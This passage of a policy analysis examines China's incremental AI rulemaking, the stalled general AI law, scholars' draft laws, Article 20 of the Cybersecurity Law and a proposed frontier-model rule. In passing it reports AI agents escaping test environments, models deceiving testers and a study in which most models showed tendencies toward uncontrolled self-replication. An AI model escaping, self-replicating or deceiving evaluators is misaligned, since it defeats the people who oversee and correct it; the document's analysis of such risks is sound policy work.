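A narrow rule spares companies that don't use the technology it covers, but this advantage shrinks as more rules are added. Caixin reports that companies complain about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories already found the rules burdensome and treated safety mainly as a matter of compliance.

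The last argument for small steps is that legislators can misjudge where the technology is going. A commentary from Fudan University warns that a hurried law may fail to keep up with AI and have little effect. Caputo's example is the EU's compute threshold, which is based on the assumption that new abilities come mainly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025 Caputo saw signs that pretraining was reaching its limits and that developers were turning to other methods. Yet in November 2026 the evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that progress in pretraining had sped up sharply that year. A legislator who relied on either forecast could have written a poor law, and a ministry can revise a short rule more easily than a legislature can amend a long statute.

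### Whether the method must fail for catastrophes

The argument against small steps has two premises and a conclusion:

1. China writes its AI rules after a harm has become visible.
2. Some catastrophic harms allow no second attempt.
3. The method must therefore fail for those harms.

The history supports only a weaker version of the claim about visible harm. Chinese rules have usually followed a visible event, but often a fairly harmless one. A face-swapped television clip prompted the work on deepfake rules. ChatGPT had done little damage in China when the CAC published its draft on generative AI. Officials acted on the agent OpenClaw because of what might go wrong. WeChat users forwarded one warning more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China, and the national emergency response team then issued separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers.

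The claim that there is no second attempt applies to only some catastrophes. A cyberattack that closed a province's hospitals could be a catastrophe by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but regulators could still act before the next one. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that had spread too widely to recall, might not give them that chance. Nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights either, even if the harm comes a year later.

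Even for these cases, the conclusion follows only if nothing less serious gives a warning first. Defenders of small steps can reply that near misses, foreign incidents and published evaluations will prompt a rule in time. There were many such warnings in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities and pose comparable risks. The Straits Times describes an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July and Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment in August.

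Chinese researchers have published warnings too. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 language models in situations that might lead an agent to copy itself, such as a sudden spike in demand or a cut in its computing resources. According to AI Safety in China, more than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

So far these events have changed official documents more than companies' duties. TC260 added examples of models escaping and deceiving testers to version 3.0 of its framework, the state security minister named Mythos in an essay, and the commerce ministry proposed export controls on hacking tools. None of this requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before it uses or releases a model in China. The summer's incidents are too recent to show that step-by-step rulemaking has failed. But the self-replication results are over a year old, which suggests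 that a published evaluation alone does little to prompt new rules.

Officials may also be looking at the wrong evaluations. According to Concordia AI, CAICT has observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on content, and they thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support.

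A near miss can prompt a rule only if the government hears about it. The OpenAI and Kimi incidents became public, but no AI rule would clearly require a developer to report an agent that briefly escaped inside a laboratory in Hangzhou and did no harm. Officials who heard about such an escape might take the lack of harm as proof that the safeguards worked.

A step-by-step approach can therefore still work if warnings come before a catastrophe, reach the regulator and lead to a rule quickly enough.

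### How long the rules took

For each rule, the table shows the number of days from the event that prompted it to the public draft, and from the draft to the day the rule took effect. The dates for the first two rules come from Sheehan's history.

| Rule | Prompt | Prompt to draft | Draft to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Articles attacking Toutiao, from 18 September 2017 | 1,439 days | 186 days | 1,625 days |
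| Deep synthesis | Face-swap clip, February 2019 | about 1,080 days | 347 days | about 1,425 days |
| Generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 132 days | 126 days | 258 days |
| AI companions | No single event | n/a | 200 days | n/a |

The table leaves out the labelling measures because they mainly spelled out existing duties. The figures also depend on which event is treated as the trigger. Counting from the CAC's block on Toutiao downloads in April 2018 would shorten the first total by about seven months. While preparing the fuller rules, regulators had issued cruder ones on both recommendation and deepfakes by the end of 2019.

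The total time fell from almost four and a half years to less than nine months, which is good evidence for taking small steps. By 2023 the CAC had a registry, an assessment procedure and experienced advisers. But ChatGPT had also alarmed governments everywhere, so experience may explain only part of the improvement. Nearly all the time saved came before the draft. The period from draft to entry into force has varied between four months and a year without a clear trend. How quickly a rule on frontier models took effect would therefore depend mostly on how soon officials decided to write one.

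An illustrative calculation shows how much the speed of rulemaking matters. Suppose serious AI incidents happen four times a year, each with a 10% chance of being an irreversible catastrophe, and regulators start work after the first one. If they need 258 days, about three more incidents happen before the rule takes effect, and the chance that all four end without catastrophe is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If they need 1,625 days, about 18 more incidents happen, and the chance falls to 0.9^19, or about 14%. Learning from near misses is a very poor plan at the slower pace. It is reasonable at the faster pace, but even then the chance of catastrophe is about one in three under these assumptions.

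Developers now update frontier models in less time than even the fastest of these rules took to make. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro by October, about three months later. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about seven months later. If regulators had started work on a rule when either original model appeared and taken 258 days, they would have finished after its successor appeared.

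Foreign models can give China some advance notice, because its own developers usually reach the same level later. Raschka put the best Chinese open model 93 days behind the first American model with the same general score. If a dangerous ability arrived with the same delay and regulators began work on the day of the American release, their draft would come 39 days after the Chinese model and the binding rule 165 days after it. The British AI Security Institute estimates a longer gap for hacking, of four to seven months. The draft might then be ready in time, but the binding rule would still come more than a month after the Chinese model.

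These delays matter less for a rule that doesn't need rewriting for each model. A standing duty to test every new frontier model would take just as long to introduce, but it would then apply to later models too. The generative AI measures already work this way for content, since a new chatbot needs a filing but not a new law.

### What became of the general law

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards drafting an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). More than three years later, China has not passed the law or published an official draft, and the wording of the plans has changed.

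In its legislative plan for 2026, published on 11 May, the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, Legal Daily reports. In its own plan, published the same day, the legislature's Standing Committee refers to "legislative projects" on the subject. It asks the departments concerned to research and draft them, and will consider them as circumstances allow. The new wording sets no deadline and could still lead to either one general law or several smaller ones.

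Officials sounded more eager to legislate in the second half of 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. In October the party's cyberspace commission listed AI among the areas for "foundational" legislation in its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Beijing News's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the state planning commission promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported.

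Officials have indicated a direction but set no date for an AI law. Research comes before drafting, and the justice minister had already promised faster research in March. Some headlines have also gone further than the officials. In July ITHome announced that the planning commission would speed up the "AI Law", but the remarks it reported were about monitoring risks, early warning and emergency response. The Standing Committee ended its session on 6 November by ratifying the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization and adopting several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no vote on an AI law.

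China's law on personal information shows how long a general law can take. At a government office's request, a team of scholars produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and the law took effect only in 2021, with little of the original text left, according to DigiChina. A general AI law has more political support now, but it would have to settle disputes about copyright, liability, data and the powers of ministries, any of which could delay a section on frontier models.

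Meanwhile, the legislature is dealing with AI piece by piece. In August 2026 it took up a revision of the road traffic law that would establish a safety system for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily. Cities and provinces are writing their own AI laws, which the state magazine Outlook, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), presents as exploratory work for more forward-looking national safety rules. Local laws can test procedures, but a developer could move a training run to another province to avoid them.

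### What the scholars' drafts offer

Four groups of scholars have published drafts of a general law. None has legal force.

| Group | Date | Treatment of frontier or general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| CASS | 2023; version 3.0 in March 2025 | Extra duties for foundation models, large models on which others build; permits for some activities |
| China University of Political Science and Law and others | 2024 | Stronger governance of advanced AI systems within a risk-based law |
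| Nanjing University | April 2026 | High-risk list includes some capabilities that may trigger "systemic risk" |
| Zhejiang University | October 2026 | Reported aims are users' rights, clearer liability and lighter compliance |

The CASS draft would change the most for frontier developers. The first version, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), covers research and development as well as the provision and use of AI. According to Webster (2023), in *Forum*, it would create a National AI Office and a "negative list" of activities that need a permit, including some development work. If the list included training very capable models, the government could step in before developers offered those models to the public. But the draft's extra oversight of foundation models relies on social responsibility reports, which could be as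 vague as many corporate reports.

Version 3.0 adds protection for whistleblowers who report potential major harms or deliberately distorted security assessments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Companies would need internal reporting systems, and central departments would open their own reporting channels. This could alert the government to a near miss inside a laboratory, which the current AI rules do little to ensure.

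A group that included Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun wrote the 2024 draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. According to The Legal 500, the draft calls for stronger governance of advanced systems and a fuller liability regime. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for catastrophes because the damage could far exceed what any developer could pay.

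The Nanjing draft is a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to later rules. It is less than half the length of the two earlier proposals. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for three further laws alongside it, to regulate risk, promote innovation and govern public bodies' use of AI. According to aisafetychina, the draft's high-risk category includes systems capable of "large-scale dissemination", deep synthesis, social mobilisation or cross-border diffusion that may trigger systemic risk. This at least grades some systems by what they can do, although several of the listed abilities come from the older concern with public opinion. Chen's separate law on risk would be the natural place for duties concerning weapons and loss of control.

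The Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Caixin's report on it opens with an illustrator whose work a company uses for training, a chatbot that gives wrong answers, and a victim of a face-swapped video. These are real problems. Simpler filing for small firms would do little harm to safety, but a law that cut pre-release procedures for everyone would weaken the CAC's best way to keep a dangerous model from being released to the public.

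### Who wants a general law, and when

Zhi Zhenfeng favours a unified law, but only once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work. That is sensible for regulating AI in hiring or advertising, but frontier models could cause the harm the law was meant to prevent before legislators reach that understanding. Zhi also suggests raising algorithm filing and security assessment to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years, which would give the CAC's informal control over chatbot releases a firmer basis.

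Dai Xin wants legislation to concentrate on an overall framework that would direct the whole industry's attention to certain values and interests, and settle who decides which questions and by what procedure. Settling who decides and how could help with catastrophic risk, because no Chinese agency now has both a clear duty to judge dangerous capabilities and the expertise to do it. Concordia AI reports that Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, has proposed an institution to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, possibly modeled on the American AI Safety Institute. Lu also wants existential risks from AI on the national security agenda.

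Opponents have also made their case in state media, where two articles in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, according to aisafetychina. In the legislature, some representatives proposed an AI law with a system for classifying risks in June 2025, according to HSF Kramer.

The clearest call for special treatment of frontier models came from people on several sides of this debate. In 2025 Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS draft, and Zhang Linghan published an article in Science with industry experts including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they praise the exemptions for research and open-source models as friendly to innovation, but also warn of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggest "a more cautious approach"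 to frontier models. They want existing rules simplified, perhaps through a consolidated law, and ask developers for more evidence that their safety measures work.

The dispute is mostly about the law's length and timing, and catastrophic risk is a side issue in much of it. China could pass a general law and still leave frontier models almost unregulated, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act did in 2021.

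### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature did add an AI provision, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promoting the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

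All of these are tasks for the state. The article contains no test, threshold, reporting requirement or deadline that the developer in Hangzhou would have to meet before training its next model. It is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which sets out general government action, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers.

Article 20 may matter more as a foundation for later rules. DLA Piper thinks it could pave the way for further AI regulation, and Zhi describes it as a solid legal basis for keeping AI reliable and controllable. A ministry needs a legal basis to add to companies' obligations, and it could cite the state's task of strengthening risk monitoring and assessment to justify a rule on testing frontier models. A developer could object that a task for the state doesn't authorise new duties for companies. That objection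 has some force, but the CAC based its earlier AI rules on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information, which were not written mainly for AI.

### One more vertical rule, for frontier models

Regulators could therefore treat frontier models as the next technology in the series. The CAC would issue "frontier model measures" jointly with the ministries for industry, science, public security and perhaps state security. Developers would notify the government before a very large training run, then test the model for dangerous capabilities during training and before using it in-house. They would report the results and any near misses, and wait for approval before launching a public service or publishing the weights.

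The exemption for internal use would not prevent this, because it limits the 2023 measures on generative AI, and a new rule of equal rank could have a different scope. Much of what such a rule would need already exists, including the registry, the filing of public chatbots and the research institutes that test for these dangers. Xinhua reported that a State Council meeting on 29 June 2026 called for a "dynamically adaptive" system of safety supervision that sorts AI by category and grade, and for better rules on testing and certification. A frontier rule would fit that instruction well.

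It would also answer the main complaint about cost. At most a few dozen developers would come near a sensible threshold, so a start-up with a travel planner would be unaffected. Graylin and colleagues heard from several people in the industry that a shortage of chips could lead laboratories to cut corners on testing. The state could respond by lending computing power for safety evaluations, which Article 20's promise to support the supply of computing power seems broad enough to cover.

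A departmental rule couldn't create a well-staffed regulator, and fines like those in earlier AI rules would barely affect a leading developer. The ministries would also have to agree on who reads the test results. The State Council could overcome some of these limits by issuing an administrative regulation, which ranks above departmental rules and doesn't need a vote in the legislature. A general law could later incorporate the measures, much as Zhi proposes for filing and security assessment.

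The first version would probably focus on misuse. Graylin and colleagues think that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical threats from criminals and terrorists has better prospects than cooperation on loss of control. Regulators could still include a few duties that address both misuse and loss of control, such as secure test environments and prompt reports of any escape. If they began in early December 2026 and worked as fast as they did after ChatGPT's release, the rule would take effect in late August 2027. At its 2026 pace, Moonshot could release two or three more models before then.
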